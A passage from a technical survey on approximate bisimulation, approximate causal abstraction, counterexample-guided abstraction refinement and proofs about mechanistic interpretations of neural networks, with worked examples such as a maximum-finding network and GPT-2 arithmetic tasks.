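The choice of c matters for systems that run for a long time. Suppose one machine always repeats an action and another repeats it each time with probability 0.99. The second is still running after n steps with probability 0.99ⁿ, which approaches 0 as n grows. With c = 1, the two machines are therefore at the maximum distance, 1, and would be even if the probability were 0.999999. With c below 1, the distance shrinks towards 0 as the probability approaches 1. Discounting also makes the distance computable to any accuracy for finite systems, because steps after the nth can change it by at most cⁿ. With c = 0.9, the first 44 steps are enough for an accuracy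 of 0.01.

This kind of distance gives a more useful answer in cases like the array with room for 100 numbers, which can't implement an unlimited set. Desharnais and colleagues compare a buffer with k places to an unlimited one. A producer gets a turn with probability r and then adds an item with probability p. The distance between the buffers is proportional to (cpr)ᵏ. With p = 0.8, r = 0.5 and c = 0.9, each extra place multiplies the distance by 0.36, so a fairly small buffer comes close to the unlimited one, though no finite buffer matches it exactly.

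Running two systems alongside the same third system provably never increases the distance between them. An engineer can therefore measure the distance between two versions of one part and use it as a bound on the distance between the whole systems that contain them.

### Staying close for a whole run

Girard and Pappas study systems whose outputs are physical quantities, such as temperatures. Their *approximate bisimulation* keeps the second and third conditions on a bisimulation but relaxes the first, so that the outputs of related states may differ by up to a fixed amount ε, called the *precision*.

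To find one, it helps to have a *bisimulation function* V, which takes a state x of one system and a state z of the other and returns a number with two properties:

- V(x, z) is at least as large as the present difference between the outputs.
- Whichever step either system takes, the other has a matching step after which V is no larger.

All pairs of states with V(x, z) ≤ ε then form an approximate bisimulation with precision ε. *Approximate bisimulation relations for constrained linear systems* (Girard and Pappas, 2007) defines the relations as these *level sets* of V.

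Two rooms, at x and z degrees, always have the same heater setting. Each minute, a room at x degrees goes to 0.9x + 1 if the heater is off and to 0.9x + 3 if it is on. The added 1 or 3 cancels in the temperature difference V = |x − z|, so V shrinks to 0.9 of its value every minute. If the rooms start 2 degrees apart, they are never further apart than that.

The proof for a whole run uses the same induction as proofs by refinement mapping. V is at most ε at the start, and no matched step raises it. Since V bounds the difference between the outputs, they stay within ε of each other, even if the run never ends.

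Now let the second room be a computer model that rounds its temperature to a whole number of degrees. Each step adds a rounding error of up to 0.5, so the difference e between room and model obeys

new e ≤ 0.9 × old e + 0.5

If e is at most 5, the right-hand side is at most 4.5 + 0.5 = 5, so a model that starts within 5 degrees of the room stays within 5 degrees forever. Rounding to tenths of a degree instead reduces the bound to half a degree.

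Girard proves a general version for *incrementally stable* systems, in which runs from different starting states gradually converge. For these systems, a sufficiently fine grid of states gives a model with any desired precision. One of his examples is the heating of a four-room building, where each room must stay between 20 and 22 degrees. A model with about 232,000 states is precise to within 0.2 degrees. Stability is essential because if each step doubled the temperature difference between the model and the building, the model would not stay close forever, however finely the states were rounded.

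### Networks that almost agree

*Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* gives an exact method that merges neurons only if they always have equal values, and in many networks few neurons do. The paper therefore also defines a δ-bisimulation, which lets neurons in a group differ by a bounded amount. The reduced network can be much smaller, but its outputs are only close to the original's. One grouping can give several reduced networks, depending on which neuron's weights represent each group.

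Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, bound the distance between the outputs of two networks given the same inputs. They merge the two networks into one and apply reachability analysis, which computes what a network can output over a region of inputs. They use the bound to compress networks to a known precision, and the compressed versions speed up verification of ACAS Xu, a set of networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft.

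The network that finds the larger of two numbers gives an example of such a bound. Suppose a compressed version drops Y2 and outputs ½ (Y1 + Y3), so its output differs from the original's by ½ Y2. If X1 is between 1 and 3 and X2 is between 2 and 4, then Y2 is between 0 and 3, so the error is at most 1.5 on every input in this region. The error reaches 1.5 when X1 = 1 and X2 = 4, where the original network outputs 4 and the compressed version outputs 2.5.

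### Measuring the error of a causal abstraction

When the two routes around the causal square end at different settings, a researcher can measure the distance between them. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, take the worst case:

error = the maximum, over all covered interventions I, of the distance between τ(Solve(M_I)) and Solve(M\*_ω(I))

They also take the maximum over the conditions outside the model, called the *context*, and use the translation of contexts that gives the smallest error. The simple model is an α-approximate abstraction if this error is at most α, and an exact abstraction if and only if it is 0.

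Their running example is El Niño, a warming of the Pacific. Earlier researchers had reduced detailed maps of wind and sea temperature to two simple variables, and the resulting model predicted the effects of wind on temperature only approximately.

Beckers and colleagues let the researcher choose the distance. The researcher might weight the variables differently and give weight 0 to one that doesn't matter, but then two different settings can have distance zero. A researcher who gives all the weight to the output can get zero error for a model whose intermediate variables are wrong.

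The worst-case error may also be too harsh. Superheating one corner of a room and freezing the rest can set the room to 70 degrees Fahrenheit, but a heater with a fan is very unlikely to do that. Beckers and colleagues therefore define a second error, which still takes the maximum over high-level interventions but averages over contexts and over the ways of carrying out each intervention, weighted by their likelihood.

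The invented cholesterol example shows how much this choice matters. Two diets both set the total to 180, but one leads to a risk of 80 and the other to a risk of 20. Predicting 50 minimises the worst error, which is then 30 for both diets. If nine people in ten follow the first diet, predicting 80 gives an average error of 6, but the prediction is wrong by 60 for everyone on the second diet.

Geiger and colleagues give a general formula with three parts to choose:

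error = S[Sim(τ(Solve(M_I)), Solve(M\*_ω(I)))], with I drawn from P

*Sim* compares two settings of the simple model, P is the kind of distribution IIA uses, and S is a statistic, such as the mean. IIA is the case where Sim is 1 if the outputs agree and 0 otherwise, and S is the mean. Using the maximum for S instead gives a worst-case error like the one Beckers and colleagues define.

(According to the paper, the simple model is an approximate abstraction if the result is above a cut-off. That is right for a similarity score such as IIA, but a distance has to be below the cut-off.)

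### Adding in tens

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the formula with a model that adds two whole numbers and a simpler one that adds only multiples of 10. The map rounds each number down to a multiple of 10. For 12 and 25, the detailed model gives 37, which rounds down to 30, and the simple model gives 10 + 20 = 30. For 17 and 25, the detailed model gives 42, which rounds down to 40, but the simple model again gives 30 because it loses the carry from the ones digits.

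(The paper writes the map with the symbol %, which in most programming languages means the remainder. That reading gives the same errors, since 7 + 5 is 12 and the remainder of 42 is 2.)

The error is 10 when the last digits add up to 10 or more, and 0 otherwise. A last digit of 0 never causes a carry, a 1 does so only with 9, a 2 with 8 or 9, and so on. That makes 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45 of the 100 pairs of last digits. If all pairs are equally likely, different statistics describe the same two models very differently:

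| Statistic | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Mean error | 4.5 |
| Largest error | 10 |
| Median error | 0 |
| Share of pairs with no error | 55% |

The paper reports a mean error of 4.5, although no pair of numbers has that error. A model that is off by 4.5 every time would have the same mean, but that would be a different kind of failure, because a constant error is easy to correct.

### What an error of zero means

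Suppose P assigns positive probability only to numbers that end in 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. Two such digits add up to at most 8, so there is never a carry and the mean error is 0, even though the two models disagree on 45 percent of all pairs of last digits. A mean error of zero therefore implies agreement only on inputs to which P assigns positive probability.

A distance of zero under a behavioural pseudometric is a stronger result, because it means that the two systems are bisimilar and so match at every step of every run. For Girard and Pappas's distance, this holds under technical conditions that every finite system meets. The distance of Desharnais and colleagues also takes averages, but over the system's own random steps, so a researcher can't make it smaller by choosing easier tests.

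Yet a pseudometric measures only how systems differ without intervention. The network for the larger number and the algorithm "compare, then select" always show the same inputs and output, so they are bisimilar and their distance is 0. However, swapping in intermediate values from other inputs can make their outputs differ, by as much as 9 for whole numbers from 1 to 10. For example, on the inputs 1 and 10, with Y1 and Y2 taken from 10 and 1, the network outputs ½ (9 + 0 + 11) = 10, while the corresponding swap makes the algorithm select 1.

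A worst-case causal error of zero would rule this out, because the maximum is taken over cases that include that swap. So for a causal claim, the error that Beckers and colleagues define is the natural counterpart of bisimilarity, and a mean error supports a weaker claim than either.

### Chains of approximations

When approximations are chained, their error bounds add up, whereas refinements and exact abstractions can be chained without loss. Girard and Pappas prove, for example, that if one system approximates a second with precision 0.1, and the second approximates a third with precision 0.2, then the first approximates the third with precision 0.3.

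When a chain contains both an approximation and an abstraction, the error bound depends on their order. Beckers and colleagues show that abstracting a detailed model exactly, then replacing the result with a model that is off by at most α, gives a total error of at most α. Replacing the detailed model first with one that is off by α, then abstracting that one exactly, gives a bound of kα, where k is the most that the map τ stretches a difference between the two detailed models.

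If distance is the largest difference in any variable, k is 2 for D = Y1 + Y2, because an error of up to 0.01 in each neuron becomes an error of up to 0.02 in D. For a yes-or-no variable, k can be much larger. If b is 1 ("yes") when Y2 = 0 and 0 ("no") otherwise, changing Y2 from 0 to 0.001 changes b by 1, so k is at least 1,000. Smaller changes in Y2 require an even larger k.

Adjusting the simple model's equations doesn't always remove the error. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, X2 copies X1, and X3 copies X2. The simple model treats X1 and X3 as one variable and X2 as another. Changing the pair can change X2, because X2 copies X1, and changing X2 changes the pair, because X3 copies X2. No model without loops can have each variable depend on the other, so removing the error requires a different grouping.

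### Twelve layers

The same arithmetic applies to a researcher who explains a network one layer at a time. Suppose a network has 12 layers, and a simple replacement for each layer gives an output within 0.01 of the original's on the same input. Suppose also that each replacement turns a difference of size e in its input into a difference of at most L × e in its output. The error then obeys

new error ≤ L × old error + 0.01

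which is the inequality for the rounded room temperature with different numbers. After 12 layers, the bound is 0.01 × (1 + L + L² + … + L¹¹).

| Layers | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 0.047 | 0.06 | 0.63 |
| 12 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 41 |

With L = 0.9, the bound never exceeds 0.1, however many layers there are. With L = 2, it is useless after 12 layers unless the outputs are in the hundreds or more. The actual error may be much smaller, because errors from different layers can cancel. But verifying per-layer bounds on a language model and combining them still requires controlling L as well as the error in each layer. L cannot be assumed to be below 1 in a transformer, because each layer adds its result to its input, so a difference in the input passes through even if the layer adds nothing.

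Average errors combine in the same way if L is a worst-case limit for the replacements. The researcher then only needs to measure each replacement's average error on the original network's activations. If L is known only for the original layers, the researcher has to measure each replacement on the slightly wrong activations that earlier replacements produce, which a test on the original activations doesn't cover.

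When the matches are exact, the bound doesn't depend on L. If each replacement reproduces its layer's output exactly on 99 percent of inputs, then at most 12 percent of inputs can have a mismatch in one or more layers. On the other inputs, at least 88 percent, the chain of replacements gives exactly the network's output, because there is no error for later layers to amplify. This requires each replacement to match its layer's whole output. An IIA of 99 percent for each layer wouldn't be enough, because IIA compares only the final answers.

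## Revising an abstraction after a counterexample

A counterexample often shows what to change in an abstraction, while an error score measures only how far the abstraction is from the system. In *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000) start model checking with a very coarse abstraction and use each counterexample to make it finer. They do this because real designs have too many states to explore. A chip with 500 yes-or-no registers, for example, has about 10¹⁵⁰ states. In the method's name, usually shortened to CEGAR, "refinement" means making the abstraction finer, not the relation between an implementation and a specification.

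### Grouping states and splitting groups

The loop has four steps:

1. Put the system's states into groups. The abstract system has one state per group. It can start in a group if any member is a starting state, and it can go from one group to another if any member of the one can go to any member of the other.
2. Check the property on the abstract system. If it holds there, it holds in the real system, and the loop stops.
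3. If it fails, the model checker returns a counterexample, which is a sequence of groups. Replay it on the real system: take the starting states in the first group, find every state in the second group that they can reach in one step, and continue to the end. If any states are left at the end, the counterexample is real and the loop reports it.
4. If no states are left at some point, the counterexample is *spurious*. Split the last group that the replay reached, and return to step 2.

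In a simplified version of an example from Clarke and colleagues, a system has states 1 to 12 and starts in 1, 2 or 3. State 1 leads to 4, 2 to 5 and 3 to 6. States 4, 5 and 6 all lead to 9, and 7 leads to 10. There are no other steps. The property to verify is that the system never enters 10, 11 or 12.

With the groups {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6}, {7, 8, 9} and {10, 11, 12}, the abstract system has a path through all four, so the check fails. Replaying this path on the concrete system leads from {1, 2, 3} to {4, 5, 6} and then to {9}, where it stops because 9 has no outgoing transition. The abstract system can continue only because it groups 9 with 7, which has a transition to the fourth group but is unreachable. Splitting the third group into {9} and {7, 8} removes the false path, and the next check succeeds with five groups.

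State 8 could have gone on either side of the split. Finding the split that adds the fewest groups is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. Clarke and colleagues settle for a quick method that puts states like 8 on the same side as 7.

### Why the loop is sound and why it ends

If the property holds in the abstract system, it also holds in the real one, because the function from states to groups is a refinement mapping from the real system to the abstract one. Every real behaviour therefore has an abstract counterpart. Step 1 makes RM1 and RM2 true by construction, even for unreachable states, so the proof needs no invariant. The property must be a requirement on all behaviours and must not distinguish between states in the same group.

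An abstract model can fail a requirement that the real system meets. Clarke and colleagues give the example of a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red, with the requirement that it always turns red again. The real light meets this requirement, but if green and yellow are grouped into one state, "go", the abstract light fails it because it can stay in "go" forever.

To replay an endless loop, the method follows it a limited number of times. A run that visits a group more often than the group has members must repeat a state, and then it can go round forever. (The paper sets the limit at the size of the smallest group in the loop. The traffic light needs one visit more, since red, green, yellow is a real run that visits "go" twice.)

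The loop ends for finite systems because each round adds at least one group and every group has at least one member. Twelve states in four groups allow at most eight splits. After eight splits, each group holds one state, so the abstract system is the same as the real system and no counterexample can be spurious.

The saving comes from stopping well before that point, which depends on a good first grouping. Clarke and colleagues base theirs on the conditions in the program. If x and y range from 0 to 2 and the program only tests whether x = y, x < y and y = 2, the nine pairs of values form five groups. They tried the method on a Fujitsu multimedia processor on which two other model checkers had failed. The method abstracted 144 of the design's roughly 350 variables and, after three refinements, found a bug that nobody had noticed.

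### Merging neurons

Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, apply the loop to neural networks, grouping neurons instead of states. They check that the output stays within an upper limit for every permitted input. To do this, they build a smaller network whose output is never below the original's, so if the smaller network stays within the limit, the original does too.

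Suppose two neurons in a layer have only positive outgoing weights, and raising either one raises the output. Merging them gives a neuron with the larger of their two weights for each incoming connection and the sum of their weights for each outgoing one. As long as the incoming values aren't negative, the merged neuron is at least as active as either original, so merging can't lower the output. For neurons that lower the output when they rise, the merged neuron takes the smaller incoming weights. A neuron with mixed effects must first be split into up to four copies, each with one kind of effect. Splitting it this way doesn't change the network's output.

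The network for the larger of two numbers needs no copies, because Y1, Y2 and Y3 all raise the output. The following calculation is not in the paper. If X1 is between 1 and 3 and X2 is between 2 and 4, the largest outputs all occur at the input (3, 4):

| Network | Formula for the output | Largest output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three neurons merged | 1.5 × (X1 + X2) | 10.5 |
| Y1 separate, Y2 and Y3 merged | ½ Y1 + (X1 + X2) | 7 |
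| Original | ½ (Y1 + Y2 + Y3) | 4 |

Suppose the output limit is 8. The fully merged network exceeds it at (3, 4), but the original outputs 4 there, so the counterexample is spurious. To choose a neuron to split off, Elboher and colleagues multiply the change in an incoming weight by the change in the neuron's value on the counterexample. For Y1, the weight on X2 went from −1 to 1 and the value from 0 to 7, which gives 14. The best scores for Y2 and Y3 are 12 and 0. Splitting off Y1, which scores highest, lowers the largest output to 7 and proves the property with two neurons instead of three. With a limit of 5, the loop would have to split again and end with the original network.

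Elboher and colleagues tested the method on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which have 300 hidden neurons each. They ran the verifier Marabou with and without the loop and gave each query 20 hours:

| | With the loop | Without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft properties: solved, of 90 | 58 | 35 |
| Aircraft properties: median time | 1,045 s | 63,671 s |
| Robustness to small input changes: solved, of 900 | 805 | 893 |
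| Robustness to small input changes: median time | 0.026 s | 15.07 s |

The medians cover only queries that both versions solved. On robustness queries, the loop was usually much faster but timed out more often. On the aircraft properties, the abstract networks on which verification finished had 385 neurons on average, more than the original 310 (which includes inputs and outputs), but were still much easier to verify. They were larger because the copying step can quadruple a network before any merging begins. Elboher and colleagues expected that it would help to stop merging before the abstraction became too coarse, but merging as far as possible and then splitting almost always took less time.

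Chau, Křetínský and Mohr (2023), in *Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks*, likewise got better results from aggressive merging followed by refinement than from moderate merging alone. They criticise the earlier scheme for requiring a single output neuron. If a network has several outputs, the engineer has to build the property into the network, and the merged version then cannot be used for any other property.

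One method replaces a neuron with a weighted combination of other neurons. Choosing the combination from the neurons' weights allows guarantees for any input. Choosing it from their activations on sample data matches the network much better on typical inputs but makes the error harder to bound.

### Proving which inputs matter

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, use the abstraction-refinement loop to explain single predictions. Their explanation is a set of input features, such as pixels, whose values guarantee the predicted class even when the other features vary within a given range. They look for a set from which no feature can be removed without losing this guarantee.

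The merged network here outputs a range for each class that always contains the original network's value. A set of features is enough to guarantee the prediction if the lowest value for the predicted class is above the highest value for every other class. The method tries removing one feature at a time and drops it if the remaining features pass this test. Otherwise, it runs the counterexample on the original network. If the original's answer also changes, the method keeps the feature. If not, it splits some merged neurons and tries again.

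In a small example with three features, keeping only the third gives the merged network an output range of 4 to 28 for one class and 17 to 59 for the predicted class. These ranges overlap, so the test is inconclusive. After one split, the ranges are 8 to 22 and 37 to 55. They no longer overlap, so the third feature alone is enough to determine the prediction.

Compared with the same search on the full network, the loop cut computing time by 41 percent on handwritten digits, 36 percent on small photographs and 56 percent on traffic signs. With a limit of 100 seconds per digit, its explanations averaged 204 features instead of 409. The loop's explanations were always sufficient, while those from two sampling-based methods, which were faster or about as slow, were sufficient in at most 25 percent of cases.

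### What to blame when a swap fails

In interpretability, a failed interchange intervention is never spurious in the CEGAR sense. A model checker finds its counterexample in the abstract system, so the counterexample must be replayed on the real one, but a failed intervention has already happened on the real network. The uncertainty is about what to repair, since the algorithm may be wrong, the alignment map may pick out the wrong activations, or the intervention may have produced activations that the network never has on its own. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is little help in deciding because, as *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) notes, it ignores the algorithm's variables and mechanisms.

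The following order of checks comes from no paper:

1. Run the base and the source without a swap. If the network gets either wrong, the failure may have nothing to do with the explanation. Li and colleagues discard such inputs for this reason.
2. Look for an ordinary input that gives the layer the same activations as the swap. If failures occur only where no such input exists, the claim may still hold for a narrower set of interventions, which the researcher then has to state.
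3. Keep the algorithm and search for another map. If one works on new inputs, the old map was at fault, as with the neuron alignment for "p and q".
4. Take two sources that give the high-level variable the same value, and swap each into the same base. If the network's outputs differ, that value covers activations that the network treats differently, and the researcher should try splitting it.

These checks are less decisive than a replay. The researcher has to choose the kind of map before step 3, because a flexible enough map fits almost any algorithm. If the search finds nothing, a better map may still exist. In step 4, the outputs may also differ because the map includes an activation that belongs to another variable.

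### Repairing the one-bit model

The one-bit model of the maximum network fails step 4 because the two earlier swaps into the base 3 and 1 gave different outputs, 4.5 and 2.5, although the bit was "no" both times. Unnatural activations (step 2) don't explain the failure, since the second swap left natural ones. Another map from Y1 and Y2 to a single bit wouldn't help. For whole-number inputs from 1 to 10, the difference between the source inputs can have ten sizes, from 0 to 9, and each gives a different output on this base.

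The value "no" is in the same position as the group {7, 8, 9}, since its members behave differently at the next step. Splitting "yes" and "no" until every value has one effect leaves 19 values, one for each difference from −9 to 9. The output rule has to change too, because "select" has no use for a number. The new rule adds half the size of the difference to half the sum of the inputs:

Z = ½ D + ½ (X1 + X2), where D = Y1 + Y2

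This is the earlier description in terms of D and S, except that the sum is computed directly from the inputs. The abstraction is now exact, so the IIA rises from 6.7 percent to 100 percent.

D has only ten values because it treats "3 ahead" and "3 behind" alike. A loop that only splits groups would never find D, because the first grouping had already separated those two cases. The original bit was therefore not a coarser version of the right variable. Repairing it changed the algorithm from "compare and select" to "add half the absolute difference to half the sum", which also changed the answer to whether the network decides which number is larger.

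Refining too far doesn't invalidate a model checker's result, because the goal is only to determine whether the property holds. If CEGAR splits every group down to single states, the extra computation is wasted but the proof is still valid. In causal abstraction, if a researcher splits every value until the algorithm is as detailed as the network, the algorithm matches the network perfectly but explains nothing about it. The researcher therefore has to limit the algorithm's complexity and test each revision on swaps that weren't used to make it.

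### Finding a missing variable

Li and colleagues carried out a loop of this kind on a version of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, which they trained to compute "(o1 and o2) or o3". Each of o1, o2 and o3 is a statement about whether two input tokens are the same or different. They began with an algorithm whose only variable was the final answer. Distributed alignment search (DAS) found a place in layer 7 where swaps of that variable succeeded 78 percent of the time.

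They then linked every pair of inputs for which the swap worked in both directions, and looked for a large set in which at least 98 percent of pairs were linked. For most inputs in that set, "o1 and o2" was false, so the answer depended only on o3. For the remaining inputs, "o1 and o2" was mostly true. This suggests that the place in layer 7 holds o3, and that the algorithm needs a separate variable for "o1 and o2". A calculation that is not in the paper supports this. If the three statements are independent and each is true half the time, a place that held only o3 would score 81 percent.

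With the new variable, DAS found an almost perfect match elsewhere in the network and a weaker one in an earlier layer. Analysing the weaker match in the same way led to o1 as the next variable. Li and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict which set a new input belongs to. This guards against a division that fits only the inputs they analysed.

One of the two sets is less informative than you would expect from its score, because when "o1 and o2" is true for both inputs, a swap succeeds even if it does nothing. The same was true of the English-speaking cities.

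### Different algorithms for different inputs

The researcher can also keep several imperfect algorithms and use each where it works. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10. Their candidate algorithms differ in what the intermediate variable holds: a single number, the sum of two, or the sum of all three.

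Up to layer 4, GPT-2 keeps the three numbers separate, and by layer 11 only the full sum is left. Between those layers, the only exact candidate is the one that holds the full sum, which Pîslar and colleagues call the trivial model. It fits every layer because it doesn't specify how GPT-2 computes the sum. Of the partial sums, X + Y fits best, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has no access to Z when it processes Y.

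A *combined causal model* divides the inputs into regions and uses a different algorithm in each. For example, it might add X and Y first when X is at most 3, and Y and Z first when X is from 4 to 6. To find the regions, the method scores every pair of inputs 0, ½ or 1 for each algorithm, according to how many of the two possible swaps succeed. It then collects inputs for each algorithm, starting with the best-connected, while the average score stays above a chosen threshold. The algorithm with the largest collection is assigned those inputs, and the process repeats on the rest. Inputs that no algorithm can handle are assigned to the trivial model.

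Faithfulness is the IIA, and *strength* is the share of inputs not assigned to the trivial model. A second task, evaluating logical expressions such as "not (X and not Y)", has only 64 possible inputs. When perfect faithfulness was required, single algorithms covered at most half of them, while two of the combinations covered 75 and 88 percent. When the required faithfulness was 80 percent, every algorithm covered all the inputs, so combining them gained nothing.

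Dividing the inputs into regions can also make a wrong hypothesis look correct. In the maximum network, the one-bit model passes every swap between inputs with the same difference, such as (5, 3) and (9, 7), because these swaps change nothing. For whole numbers from 1 to 10, grouping inputs by difference gives 19 regions, and the model is perfectly faithful in each. Faithfulness alone therefore doesn't reveal the error. Strength does if each algorithm may be assigned only one region, because the largest region, the ten pairs of equal numbers, contains just 10 percent of the inputs.

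### Automating the revision

*EvoSCM* (2026) automates more of this work by using a language model to revise several competing causal models of a system. The language model picks the intervention on which the candidates disagree most, and each candidate predicts the result before the intervention is run. The language model then looks for patterns in the wrong predictions, edits the candidates and checks each edited version against all the earlier interventions. For the maximum network, "compare and select" and "half the difference plus half the sum" agree on every ordinary run, so picking the largest disagreement would mean choosing a swap, such as the one for which they predict 1 and 4.5.

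EvoSCM works with variables that are observable from the start, so it doesn't have to decide whether a map caused a failure. A version for neural networks would have to revise the algorithm and the map together, and could easily repair the wrong one.

The method in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) requires no initial hypothesis. The paper proves that an existing causal discovery algorithm also finds a causal abstraction if the detailed system has a low-rank structure, meaning roughly that a few hidden factors account for the connections among many variables. According to the paper, this assumption suits biology well, because many genes or neurons do similar jobs.

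## Proofs about explanations of neural networks

Sampled swaps leave most cases untested, however good the revised explanation looks. Since 2024, several groups have tried to go further, and some have proved statements about explanations of trained networks, not just handcrafted ones like the adding network. The results differ in which inputs they cover and in whether they concern only the network's outputs or also what happens inside it. Arithmetic without a named source is not taken from any paper.

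### The largest of four numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. For each transformer, they proved a lower bound on accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

Each transformer has a single attention head, which gives every number in the input a weight and combines information about the numbers in proportion to those weights. Gross and colleagues found that the weight is multiplied by about 3.4 each time the number increases by 1, and that the head copies the numbers it weights heavily. On the input 20, 19, 19, 19, the 20 gets a little over half of the total weight. Numbers much smaller than the largest get almost none.

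The simplest proof is to run the transformer on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. A shorter proof uses the structure of the attention head. For example, the input 12, 30, 7, 25 contains 12 and 7 besides its largest number, 30, and its last number, 25. Because the head averages, the prover only has to check simpler inputs in which one value fills the remaining places, such as 12, 30, 12, 25 and 7, 30, 7, 25. If the transformer is right on all of these, it is right on the original input too. The number of cases is then on the order of 64³ instead of 64⁴.

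A third family of proofs avoids even these cases by finding the worst value of each part of the network separately. The resulting bound can be very pessimistic. Suppose, for example, that a score is the sum of two parts, y and −y, where y is between 0 and 10. The score is always 0, but minimising each part separately gives 0 + (−10) = −10, because the two parts use different values of y. Gross and colleagues reduce this pessimism by moving the average effect of the shared variable from one part to the other before minimising, which gives the correct 0 in this example.

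| Proof | Operations | Certified accuracy, average of 151 models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check the simpler inputs | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Bound the parts separately | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without moving the average | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times less work than the first. Most of the accuracy it fails to certify is not real error, because the proof counts an input as wrong whenever it can't show that the transformer is right. Gross and colleagues call this approach *pessimal ablation* because, unlike mean ablation, it gives the unexplained parts of a network the values that hurt performance most.

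They tried 102 proof strategies and found that the shorter ones need more understanding of the network. The bound also reflects how accurate that understanding is. The table of attention scores is close to a single pattern in which larger numbers get more weight, and this pattern is about 620 times stronger than the next. Among proofs of the same length that keep only this pattern, the bound tends to be tighter for transformers that follow it more closely.

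The main obstacle is small errors that have no known structure. The table of scores is a product of several matrices. If a proof simplifies each matrix and assumes the worst about how the leftover errors combine, the bound becomes useless, although the actual combined error is tiny. Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation for why such errors don't build up.

The resulting theorem is about accuracy and contains no internal variables. The explanation has the same role as a refinement mapping, in that the prover needs it but it doesn't appear in the conclusion. A wrong explanation can make the bound useless but not false. The theorem is weaker than refinement because it allows some wrong outputs, and it doesn't establish a causal abstraction because it doesn't cover swaps of internal values.

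Later in 2024, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* used such proofs to compare rival explanations of networks that had learned to combine elements of a group, such as two ways of rearranging four objects. The paper converts its own explanation and earlier ones into proofs of accuracy. Its own explanation gives shorter proofs and tighter bounds, which the paper takes as evidence that the earlier explanations were incomplete.

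### Axioms for a network that checks formulas

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, wanted a standard that also looks inside the network. They borrowed the functions α and γ from abstract interpretation. Here α translates activations into the explanation's symbols, and γ translates symbols back into activations. If both the network and the explanation work in steps, four axioms compare them:

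- **Prefix equivalence:** run the network for i steps and translate its state. The result equals the explanation's state after i steps.
- **Component equivalence:** the same comparison for step i alone, starting from the network's own translated state.
- **Prefix replaceability:** run the explanation for i steps, translate its state into activations and let the network finish. The output equals the network's usual output.
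- **Component replaceability:** the same with only step i replaced.

Each equation must hold with probability at least 1 − ε on inputs drawn from a chosen distribution. The componentwise axioms don't imply the prefix axioms, because errors from separate steps can add up.

The main test case is a two-layer transformer trained on *2-SAT*, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a formula such as "(x0 or x1) and (x1 or not x2)". Each formula has ten clauses and at most five variables, so there are only 32 assignments to try. The transformer is right on 99.76 percent of test formulas. According to the explanation, its first layer groups the input into clauses. In the second layer, 34 neurons respond to formulas satisfied by particular assignments, and the transformer answers "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active.

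Palumbo and colleagues described the neurons in two ways. The simpler description lists the assignments that activate each neuron. The other is a decision tree, which can also express that an assignment lowers a neuron's activity. The percentages are upper ends of 95 percent confidence intervals:

| Part of the explanation | Internal states differ | Output changes when it replaces the network's steps so far |
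| --- | --- | --- |
| Grouping into clauses | 0.004% | 4.2% |
| Neurons, decision trees | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Neurons, simple lists | 30.9% | 0.3% |

The simple lists are wrong about the neurons far more often than the decision trees are, yet replacing the network's steps with the lists changes fewer outputs. A researcher who compared only outputs would therefore prefer the less accurate description of the neurons. For this reason, Palumbo and colleagues criticise interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which also compares only outputs.

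Even the output figures depend on the value γ gives active neurons. That value is 2, although α counts any neuron above 0.5 as active. Without this amplification, replacing the steps changes about 25 percent of outputs with the decision trees and 13.5 percent with the lists.

How finely α divides states matters as well. Palumbo and colleagues also tested a published explanation of a transformer that adds numbers modulo 113. For one step, the match was perfect when they counted two states as equal if both had the same effect on everything later. When they instead rounded the values to one decimal place, no state matched.

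The axioms use the vocabulary of abstract interpretation, but the evidence that they hold is statistical. The 0.004 percent in the table, for example, is the bound that would follow from testing about 80,000 formulas without a mismatch. The replacements also come from the same input as the rest of the run, so a correct explanation always predicts that the output stays the same. Satisfying the axioms is therefore weaker than causal abstraction, because no predicted change is tested, but stricter than a high IIA, because the internal states must match too.

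*Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (2024) gives a proof about a transformer that solves formulas, though the transformer was constructed for the purpose. The transformer writes out the steps of DPLL, a search method that tries a value for a variable, works out the consequences and backtracks if they conflict. The paper defines a function that maps the text so far to a state of the search. It proves that whenever the search is unfinished, the text will map to a state DPLL could reach next after some number of further tokens.

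That is essentially a refinement proof, and the tokens between states are stuttering steps. DPLL doesn't specify which variable to try next, so the proof defines the choice as whatever the transformer picks. The result covers every formula of a given size. But the states are in the text the transformer writes, so the proof doesn't have to establish what any activation represents.

### What a neural network verifier decides

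Proofs about trained networks with many neurons usually rely on a *neural network verifier*. It takes a network f, a region P of inputs and a set Q of bad outputs, and tries to decide whether f maps any input in P to an output in Q.

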